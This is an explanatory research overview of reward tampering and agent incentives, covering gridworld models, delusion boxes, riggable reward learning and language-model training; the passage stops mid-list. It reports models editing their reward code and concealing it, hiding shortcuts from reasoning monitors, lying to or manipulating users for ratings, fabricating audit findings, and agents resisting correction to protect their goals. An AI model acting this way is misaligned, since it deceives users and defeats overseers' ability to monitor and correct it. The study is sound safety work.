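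Under this definition, a thermostat on a wall is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if its heater started to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently in that case. Likewise, a frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A developer who applies this kind of test therefore learns more about what training optimizes than about what the trained model pursues.

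The proof that the procedure finds the right graph relies on strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, break ties consistently and be able to learn about each intervention. Real learners can fail to respond optimally. For example, Q-learning that records executed actions learns the same policy however often a supervisor overrides it, so the procedure would find no arrow from the override to the policy, although an optimal agent would adapt. The procedure also merges agents that share a utility, so it finds a single agent when a robot helps a human and has the human's utility as its own.

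The result also depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the modeler leaves the cheese out of the mouse graph, the mouse's position becomes the utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the procedure finds an agent when the modeler labels certain variables as mechanisms, but finds none in essentially the same causal model without the labels. It instead proposes a graded measure based on how well one can predict a variable by assuming that it optimizes a given utility. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that this kind of definition remains conceptually ambiguous. A mouse that always runs to the cheese is easy to predict if one assumes that it wants to reach the cheese's location, but it may or may not have the goal of eating cheese.

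### When modeling choices change the answer

Kenton and colleagues re-examined the click example using mechanisms and found that the redesigned graph can be read in two ways. Everitt and colleagues intended the click model to predict what the *original* user would click on, and suggested training it on posts offered one at a time. But companies often fit such models to past browsing data, which already include the effects of earlier posts on users.

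In the numerical example, users who saw two angry posts clicked on 60% of them on average, while users who saw two calm posts clicked on 50%. A model fitted to these averages predicts 1.2 clicks for two angry posts and 1 for two calm ones, so the recommender goes back to showing angry posts. If users had reacted differently, the click model would have been different, and so would the recommender's policy. The ordinary graph doesn't show this dependence, which runs through the mechanisms.

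Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only when no mechanism other than an agent's policy responds to another mechanism. This condition seriously limits the criterion's use for systems that learn their reward from data. It also means that a missing path rules out an incentive only if the modeler has checked how each part of the system came about.

Paul Christiano raised a different problem in 2019, concerning actor-critic systems. If the critic is drawn as the only agent, its utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and neither the world's state nor the reward lies on a path from its decision to that utility. The criterion then rules out an incentive to control either one, although the system as a whole clearly acts to get reward. The experimental procedure finds two agents, because the actor adapts to the critic's predictions, and the single-agent criterion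 doesn't apply to two. A coarser graph that treats the actor and critic as one agent has the path action → state → reward, so the criterion allows the incentive.

Kenton and colleagues suggested the coarser graph but didn't justify it. Jørgensen and colleagues proved in 2026 that it is a valid simplification, in the sense that interventions on the coarse model have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the detailed one. They also proved a partial converse, that under certain conditions a group whose parts never adapt to changes elsewhere can form an agent only in a trivial sense.

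Whether a group can be drawn as a single square may also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose citizens, 1,000 in total, voted on how much their own country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a simple utility function. Compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same, this method reduced the error by 89% when the median vote decided and by 95% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting scheme. The method increased the error by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

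## Reward functions and sensors that the agent can change

A reward is usually the output of a program that runs on a computer and reads sensors. An agent that can reach the computer or the sensors may be able to raise its reward without doing its task. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2021) analyzes when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward in this way, and which changes to its objective remove the incentive.

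### What counts as tampering

Suppose stepping on a certain tile makes every rock worth a point from then on. A standard Markov decision process can represent this by including in the state whether the agent has stepped on the tile. Stepping on it is then a good move, like picking up a key, and the formalism has no separate category for cheating.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that one can't identify tampering in a standard decision process. Someone first has to label part of the environment as the implemented reward function, the program that actually computes the reward. Their model therefore adds four things:

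- Θₜ, the implemented reward function at time t
- Θ*, the intended reward function
- a rule for how Θₜ changes, which can depend on Θ*, the state and the agent's action
- a set of conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually

The agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ) in state Sₜ, while the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*). The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences Θₜ by breaking one of the conditions. A user's correction also changes Θₜ but isn't tampering.

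### Five agents in one gridworld

Their main example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, it gets a reward for every object there. Two tiles hold the values of a rock and a diamond, which are either +1 or −1, and stepping on a tile flips its value. The user wants diamonds (+1) and no rocks (−1), but the tiles start with these values swapped. If the agent walks through the user's square, which is next to its starting point, the user corrects both tiles. This works only if the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the tiles.

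Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. Five kinds of agent then behave as follows.

| Agent | Behavior | In the goal area | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Avoids the user, flips the diamond tile | Two rocks, one diamond | −1 |
| Current-reward, change-aware | Avoids the user and the tiles | Two rocks | −2 |
| Current-reward, change-blind | Walks through the user's square | One diamond | +1 |
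| Direct learner | Goes to the user to learn the goal | One diamond | +1 |
| Counterfactual | Predicts the user's correction | One diamond | +1 |

The standard agent maximizes the reward it will observe. When both tiles are at +1, it observes a reward of 3 per step, more than it could get any other way.

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, while designing "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. In 2007, he proposed that such a program evaluate possible futures with the reward function it has *now*. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. At time k, the two kinds of agent maximize the expected values of these sums:

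- standard: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)
- current-reward: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The sums differ only in which reward function scores each future state. Θₖ is already fixed when the agent acts, so no action can change it. The current-reward sum therefore leaves out the effect an action has by changing how later states are scored.

A reward function also determines what the agent will do later, and the current-reward sum doesn't specify whether the agent should plan for that. The change-aware agent does plan for it, and predicts that if it passes the user, it will later bring in the diamond and keep the rocks out. Its current function values rocks, so that future is worth −1 per step, compared with +2 for avoiding the user, and the agent avoids the user. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would generally protect their goals for this reason.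 In this example, the change-aware agent never tampers with the tiles, but it does even worse than the standard agent by the user's standards.

The change-blind agent plans as though it will keep maximizing its current reward function for the rest of the episode. It expects to collect two rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it takes the shorter route, through the user's square. The user corrects the tiles, and the agent has the right reward function from the next step on. The same idea makes an agent safely interruptible. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like the change-blind agent and some versions of Sarsa like the change-aware one.

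Indifference to correction works here partly because the user is standing in the way. If the user stood in a far corner, the change-blind agent would have no reason to go there and would just collect rocks. Unlike the change-aware agent, it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a 2016 paper by Everitt and others warned that an agent indifferent to changes in itself might therefore modify itself.

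*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) tested the idea on a version of the gridworld where the reward starts out correct but there are more rocks than diamonds. The agent can push around the words that define the reward. A standard agent quickly learned to move a word so that rocks gave reward, and then collected rocks. The current-reward agent learned separate predictions for the number of rocks and the number of diamonds in the goal area, and maximized whichever the current words rewarded. It earned less reward than the standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds.

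This design needs "query access", meaning that the agent can find out what reward the current reward function would give in states that haven't happened. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expect this to be fairly easy to add to most algorithms that plan with a model of the world, but harder for algorithms without one.

### Three assumptions

The results for current-reward agents depend on assumptions that are easy to miss.

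The reward function must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, the agent might rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Their cooperation could make the change worthwhile even by the old function's standards.

The reward function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Suppose the user knows which of two doors is locked, and the way they repair a damaged reward function reveals which one. A change-aware agent could then gain by damaging the function and watching the repair. This assumption is unnecessary for a change-blind agent, as long as it plans as though it will never see later reward functions.

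Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that it may score the state of the world but not which reward function is in force. If a robot gets a point for every day it runs the latest version of its reward function, it has a reason to cause updates, even if it always judges the future by its current function.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems won't fully meet these assumptions. For example, an agent with public source code violates the first assumption as soon as anyone reads the code and reacts to it.

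### Treating the reward as something to learn

The last two agents in the table can plan for corrections without resisting them. The direct learner treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the world, and the user's behavior as evidence about it. The agent cannot change this fact, so tampering with the evidence would only leave the agent less informed. It therefore goes to the user as soon as possible. If the grid also contained advice that the agent knew to be unreliable, the agent would ignore it.

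The designer has to tell the agent how the evidence relates to the intended reward, though, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relation from experience. One proposal is to assume that the user pursues the task more or less rationally, but this doesn't describe evidence that the agent has corrupted. If the designer gets the relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

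The programming is also easy to get wrong. One obvious shortcut, scoring every simulated future with a best guess about the reward based on the data so far, produces a change-blind agent, which has no incentive to consult the user. To value information, the agent has to account for what it would learn along each possible path.

The counterfactual agent maximizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy. In the gridworld, this policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user reacts, it can predict that the tiles would have ended up rewarding diamonds under that policy, whatever it actually does to them. The designer no longer has to specify how the evidence relates to the truth, as long as the user reacts in a stable way that the agent can learn.

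The drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction. For example, a user might see the agent push a rock dangerously close to a window and change its reward function to forbid this. The agent may disregard the change because the user would never have made it under the safe policy, which never moves rocks.

Both learners also have a reason to seek information, which is usually good but could lead them to interrogate the user by force. Everitt and colleagues suggest making an agent that learns its reward in one of these ways but is indifferent to changes in *how* it learns. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, which would make the agent an ordinary change-blind one.

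### Can the agent influence what it learns?

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) starts from the learning process instead of the agent's objective. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as its reward function. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives a reward of 1. The child's choice of parent may influence the answer, depending on what each parent would say.

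They call a learning process uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts about the environment. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that after any history h

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's actions can then affect how much it finds out about μ, but not which reward function is right. If the parents always agree, asking either one is learning of this kind.

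A weaker property is being unriggable, which means that the agent's actions can't change the expected reward function. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The process is then unriggable, because the child's choice of which parent to ask doesn't make either career more likely. But if the parents disagree, that choice still determines the career. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

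Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its *opponent* wins. Each reward function is still equally likely after the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

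A riggable process can also lead the agent to choose a policy that is worse than another by every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of every riggable process can be relabeled so that the best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy by every one of them.

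They also trained agents by Q-learning on a small grid where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent updates on the answer of the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it gives each career a weight of one-half. The counterfactual agent treats whatever the mother would have said as correct, because its default policy is to go to her. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy, and the last two columns use the mother's answer as the true reward.

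| What the parents would say | Standard, own estimate | Standard, true value | Counterfactual, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each at random | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, chosen at random | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother just to hear an answer that is already certain, because its reward function doesn't change until it asks. In the second, it avoids both parents and goes directly to the money, because half of its reward function still rewards the money as long as it doesn't ask. The third row is the unriggable case, where it asks the father because he is closer.

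The same counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about an envelope that contains a reward function. "Maximize the reward that was written here an hour ago" is safe. "Maximize the reward that will be written here in an hour" gives the agent an incentive to write its own. "Maximize the reward that would have been written here if we had never turned you on" is also safe. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

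In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the tiles in rocks and diamonds are riggable, because the agent's route determines which reward function it ends up with. They remain riggable with a change-blind agent, but that agent has no incentive to exploit this. This approach can be the better option in practice, because Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable. An uninfluenceable process requires the designers to work out in advance what counts as evidence, and even what counts as "asking" or as a "parent".

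### The delusion box

Protecting the reward function doesn't help if the agent can tamper with its input. In another version of the gridworld, the reward function never changes, but it counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area, and that view covers only four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special tile, like taping a picture to a camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to add four fake diamonds and then go to look at the goal area.

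In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) describe the extreme case, which they call a delusion box. Every observation from the world passes through the box before it reaches the agent, and part of each of the agent's actions is a program that determines what the box does to the observation. They consider which kinds of idealized agent would use the box.

An agent that maximizes reward would program the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects to earn without using the box if the box exists. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, while not using it gives at most P·r + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

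An agent that seeks a particular goal would use the box to show itself the goal if that were quicker than reaching it. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, because it would see only what it had programmed and learn nothing. Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments, not full proofs. They also point out that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box. Schmidhuber's method keeps the agent from replacing its reward function, but the reward is still wrong if the function receives false observations.

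The agent often needs accurate observations to make decisions. If it shares its sensors with the reward function, corrupting them also harms those decisions. Everitt and colleagues note that giving the reward function its own sensors removes this drawback and so makes tampering more attractive.

### Rewards based on histories or beliefs

One remedy is to compute the reward from everything the agent has done and observed so far. The reward can then depend on whether the agent visited the tile that produces fake diamonds. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, a reward function that avoids the problem exists, since it can give reward only as long as the agent has followed that sequence. In the gridworld, the sequence is one step up, then steps to the right, then stop.

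Designers use a reward function when they don't know the right sequence of actions in advance, so it has to recognize success however the agent achieves it and distinguish real success from a convincing fake. Even a reward function that does this perfectly doesn't stop the agent from tampering with it, because it can't penalize anything after the agent has replaced it.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a design called an observation-utility maximizer. The agent uses its own utility function to evaluate whole histories, instead of trying to predict a reward signal, and it can keep learning what that function should be. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) remark in *Embedded Agency* that an advanced reward maximizer works against every safeguard added to it, and that this problem disappears with Dewey's design. But if the agent learns its utility function from people, it may still gain by manipulating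 them, for example by giving them a drug that makes them easier to please.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an early toy experiment in which agents chose among states where the reward sensor was accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3. A reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. Another agent treated the reward only as evidence about what was valuable, and could take only actions that kept the signal consistent with its beliefs. Under most settings, this constraint limited it to states with an accurate sensor.

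The alternative is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens still knows how many real ones there are. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) defines utility on the state of an environment model that the agent learns first. In his main example, the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses a hidden variable that follows a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent can use a "delusion box" to overwrite its observations, but it would then miss the disruptions, and its guesses would get worse as they accumulated. Hibbard proves that this agent never uses the box.

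The proof covers only this example. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would need no more observations, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. The utility function also has to refer to things in a model that doesn't exist yet. A designer who writes "John Smith is healthy" relies on the finished model to contain something recognizable as John Smith and his health.

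Learned models can also change how they represent the same belief. Suppose one model stores 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then reward the opposite behavior. Ordinary further training can cause this without any tampering. A change-aware agent therefore has a reason to preserve its model of the world or to adjust its reward function to match the new model, while a change-blind agent has no reason to do either.

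Belief-based rewards also fail if the agent's beliefs are wrong. Hibbard answers in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-deception, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get shot while drying their hair. This is fair, but it doesn't cover an agent with accurate beliefs that its reward function misinterprets, which Everitt and colleagues count as a remaining way to game the reward. They do show that, under their assumptions, an agent with belief-based rewards has no incentive for either kind of tampering if it is indifferent to changes in both its reward function and its model.

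### Do the results apply to trained agents?

All of these results concern the optimization target, not what a trained network ends up doing, which Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

Metoyer (2026) found a large gap between the two in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, which trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also got an internal reward for relieving three simulated needs, such as a need to explore, and some had an extra action that reset all the needs to zero. The needs could add at most 0.75 to an episode's total reward. In each of 200 sampled layouts, some way of completing the task earned more than that, so the best policy uses the reset once or twice and still reaches the goal.

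The trained agents did not find this policy. Without the reset, agents learned the task reliably in 71 of 80 training runs. With it, they did so in only 2 of 80, and their actions stayed close to random. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned the task in every run. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a similar drop, from 20 successful runs out of 20 to 4, with an internal reward that a search procedure had designed. Analyzing the objective would have shown that the reset was worth using, but not that its presence would stop the agents from learning the task.

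The gap limits the theory's guarantees, but the theory is still relevant. If tampering raises the reward, training tends to reinforce it whenever the agent comes across it, and more capable agents are more likely to find it. Removing the incentive removes this pressure, though a network could still learn to tamper for some other reason. The theory also correctly predicted the behavior of at least one trained agent, which kept collecting diamonds in the early gridworld experiment.

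A second objection is that many trained policies never use a reward function, because only the training procedure does. Such an agent has no current reward function to evaluate its plans with, so the advice to use one doesn't obviously apply.

However, training updates can reinforce behavior that inflates the reward even if the policy never consults its reward function. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained small language models that graded their own answers. On a summarization task, when the grade served as the reward, the average grade ended up about 0.92 above the measured quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was about 0.55 when the models still graded themselves but the reward came from elsewhere. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, but using the grade as the reward increased it considerably.

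If the updates carry the incentive, one can also apply the remedy there. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use the agent's current values to decide which experiences it should learn from:

1. The agent takes a step and observes a reward. If the reward is close to what its learned reward model predicted, it stores the experience as usual.
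2. Otherwise it makes two copies of its networks and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores both resulting policies with its current reward model and value estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

One test used a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raises the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. The new method did about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, in this test and on three other gridworlds and three simulated robots. Looking ahead in step 2 is essential, since comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the value estimates already favor the hack.

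The simpler method of freezing a reward model fitted to the initial data, without any screening, matched the true-reward learner on five of the seven tasks. It failed where the initial model contained errors.

The method needs initial data free of hacking, and it did no better than the ordinary learner when it lacked such data. It also didn't solve input tampering by itself. In one gridworld, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, and the method worked only when the researchers evaluated policies with a model of the world that the bucket couldn't corrupt. On the simulated robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

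Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. In the original gridworld, where the tiles wrongly favor rocks at first, the method would probably reject experiences in which the agent is rewarded for diamonds, because a policy of collecting diamonds scores badly by the agent's current values. The user's correction would then have no more effect on this agent than on the change-aware one.

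## Where the boundary falls in language-model training

A language-model agent's training run has many more parts than a gridworld, and some have more than one role. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that books flights. The agent reads the request, writes out some reasoning, calls a tool that runs the program, reads the error message, edits the code and sends a final answer. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) analyze a simplified coding agent of this kind in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Its reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that rates answers.

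### One training run, part by part

| Part | Role in training | Can the agent influence it during an episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Given | No |
| Written reasoning | Adjusted; scored only if a grader reads it | Writes it |
| Final answer | Adjusted and scored | Writes it |
| Tool outputs | Given | Yes, through its tool calls |
| User | Given; also a scorer if feedback counts as reward | Yes, through its replies |
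| Reward model | Scorer, usually frozen during the run | Only through the text it rates |
| Grading code | Scorer | Only if the agent can reach the files or what they read |
| Other copies of the model | Given if frozen; adjusted if they share the weights in training | Yes, if they exchange text |

The last row is the least settled. A copy of the model may play the user, grade the answers or work alongside the agent. If the grader shares the agent's weights, each update changes the grader as well as the policy, as in Africa and Ting's experiment with models that graded themselves. The usual update still treats the grade as a fixed number.

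The policy also has internal divisions. One set of weights writes the reasoning, the tool calls and the answer, so we can't tell from a higher score which of them improved. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) studied this in agents that answer questions with a search engine, splitting their work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and extracting the answer. It tested all 16 ways of assigning these roles to either the trained model or its untrained predecessor, with live search results coming from outside the policy, and credited each role with its average contribution. Writing better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the total gain. In larger models, and in those that already formatted their answers well, more of the credit went to extracting the answer and less to reasoning.

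### Fixed text and the model's own text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text that already exists. Its predictions can't change that text, so the loss has no indirect term.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, and everything it writes becomes part of the input for what comes next. Let yₜ be a piece of text the model writes, oₜ a piece that comes from a tool or a user, and hₜ everything before it. The log-probability of a whole transcript τ is

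log p(τ) = Σ log π(yₜ | hₜ) + Σ log P(oₜ | hₜ).

Only the first sum depends on the parameters θ. If the scorer is fixed, the slope of the average reward R is therefore

average of [R(τ) · Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)].

The gradient terms no longer include the tool and the user, but both still affect R(τ). Suppose one search query leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and another 30%. Training makes the first query more common without computing a gradient through the search engine. "Given" in the table therefore means only that updates don't change that part. Training can still reward the model for influencing it, as policy gradients did with the coin that responded to each forecast.

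Pretraining limits the strategies that reinforcement learning can draw on. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can select different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems, and that this selection sometimes matters more than improving a strategy. If the fixed pretraining text contains examples of both solving a task and getting around its tests, reinforcement learning can select either.

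### When the score reaches the reasoning

Written reasoning is part of the policy in every such run, since updates change how the model writes it. Developers can choose whether the score depends on it directly. If only the answer earns reward, training puts pressure on the reasoning only to the extent that it affects the answer. If a grader also scores the reasoning, training optimizes the reasoning as well, and the model can learn to write reasoning that scores better without changing what it does.

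In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well, according to Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng's *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

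If those features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut, rather than from a large fall in the number it took and mentioned.

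An example with made-up numbers shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose 80% of solutions are honest work, 18% are shortcuts the model mentions in its reasoning and 2% are shortcuts it doesn't mention. Honest work often fails and earns 0.4 on average. A shortcut earns 1, but a penalty of 0.6 for mentioning it reduces that to 0.4. If each round of training scales each kind's share in proportion to its reward, the shares after two rounds are about 72%, 16% and 11%. Shortcuts have risen from 20% to 28% of all solutions, but someone who only read the reasoning would see them fall from 18% to 16%.

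The penalty limits shortcuts in this example, which would have reached 61% without it. But it also raises the share of shortcuts that are silent to 41%, which would otherwise have stayed at 10%. A developer who relies on the reasoning to find shortcuts may prefer to train without the penalty, because the shortcuts would be easier to see even though there would be more of them.

The Google result is good evidence that the boundary affects what the model writes, because the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the boundary caused the 26% increase in hacking, which could have come from training on a score the model could raise with shortcuts. The Google run was also small and did not produce a released model. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what models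 write in their reasoning.

Keeping the reasoning out of the score is hard in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for failing to do so ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). It adds that developers can lose information even without penalizing the reasoning, because selecting against the reward hacking they notice may favor hacking they don't notice. Even when the score depends only on the answer, training can still affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

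### Users who also give the reward

A user who rates a chatbot's replies is part of the chatbot's environment as well as its scorer, so the chatbot can raise its reward by being more helpful, by misleading the user, or by changing what the user wants.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. Each round of training had three steps:

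1. The current chatbot talks to many simulated users.
2. The users' ratings sort the especially good and bad conversations into thumbs up and thumbs down.
3. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely, and the new chatbot starts the next round.

In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful. If they did it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model showed almost none in most settings.

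Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in a therapy-like setting easy to exploit. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else appropriately. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 1 point with an exploitable user and lowers it by 1 with anyone else. A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would lose 0.96 points on average by encouraging everyone. But if it can tell the groups apart, it can encourage only the 2% and lose nothing with the rest. In the experiment, the chatbot could identify exploitable users from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on it.

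Mixing safety data into training did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These experiments show that training on exploitable feedback can cause manipulation, because the behavior was rare before training and common afterwards. They don't isolate the effect of letting users' reactions count, which would take a second run in which users made the same choices whatever the chatbot advised. The booking case is closer to a faulty sensor than to a changed user, since a user who could see the tool's output would have little reason to reward the lie. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, including the good experiences that followed harmful choices.

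A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively. The following month, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Tests with a small number of users had favored the update, so the outer loop of choosing which version to release did not catch the problem either. The case fits a model learning to please its scorers, but OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that separated their effects.

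### Graders within reach

An agent may also be able to influence the code that grades it. Formal models of reward tampering describe what an ideal agent would do with access to its reward function. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model would do. They trained the model on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with agreeing with a user's politics and ending with editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

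The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and tried to conceal the change in 7 of those. A model not trained on the earlier tasks never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to exploit the earlier tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The comparison shows that the earlier training mattered. Both models had access to the reward code, so the boundary was the same, but their training histories differed. Training had also never rewarded this kind of tampering. The result is therefore about how learned behavior generalizes, whereas the gridworld results were about which behavior an objective favors.

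An agent can exploit a reward model or judge even if it can't alter the code. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for unwanted behavior. The auditor was the policy, the models it investigated were part of its environment, and a separate model judged the results. When the judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

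Rosu and Wang got better results when the judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. They also had to include models with nothing to find, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Because the boundary did not change, these results support a better scoring method but aren't evidence of a boundary effect.

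Models also exploit graders outside experiments designed to produce that behavior. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes hardcoding test cases and training on test sets as routine for current AI systems. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) also treats the incident as reward hacking. The incident is consistent with the idea that training on scores gives models a reason to investigate the scorer, but without a comparison group, it can't show that such training caused the behavior. The problem may be shrinking. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report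 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model can exploit a grader without any concept of being graded. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward *hacking*, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, from reward *seeking*, which is reasoning about what would be rewarded and acting on it. An agent that made a simulated boat spin in circles for points was reward hacking, though it had no concept of reward. A model is reward seeking without hacking if it considers faking a test result but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

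Such a model is hard to tell apart from one that wants to do what its developers intended, because both do the same thing whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader rewards one thing and users or company leaders prefer the opposite.
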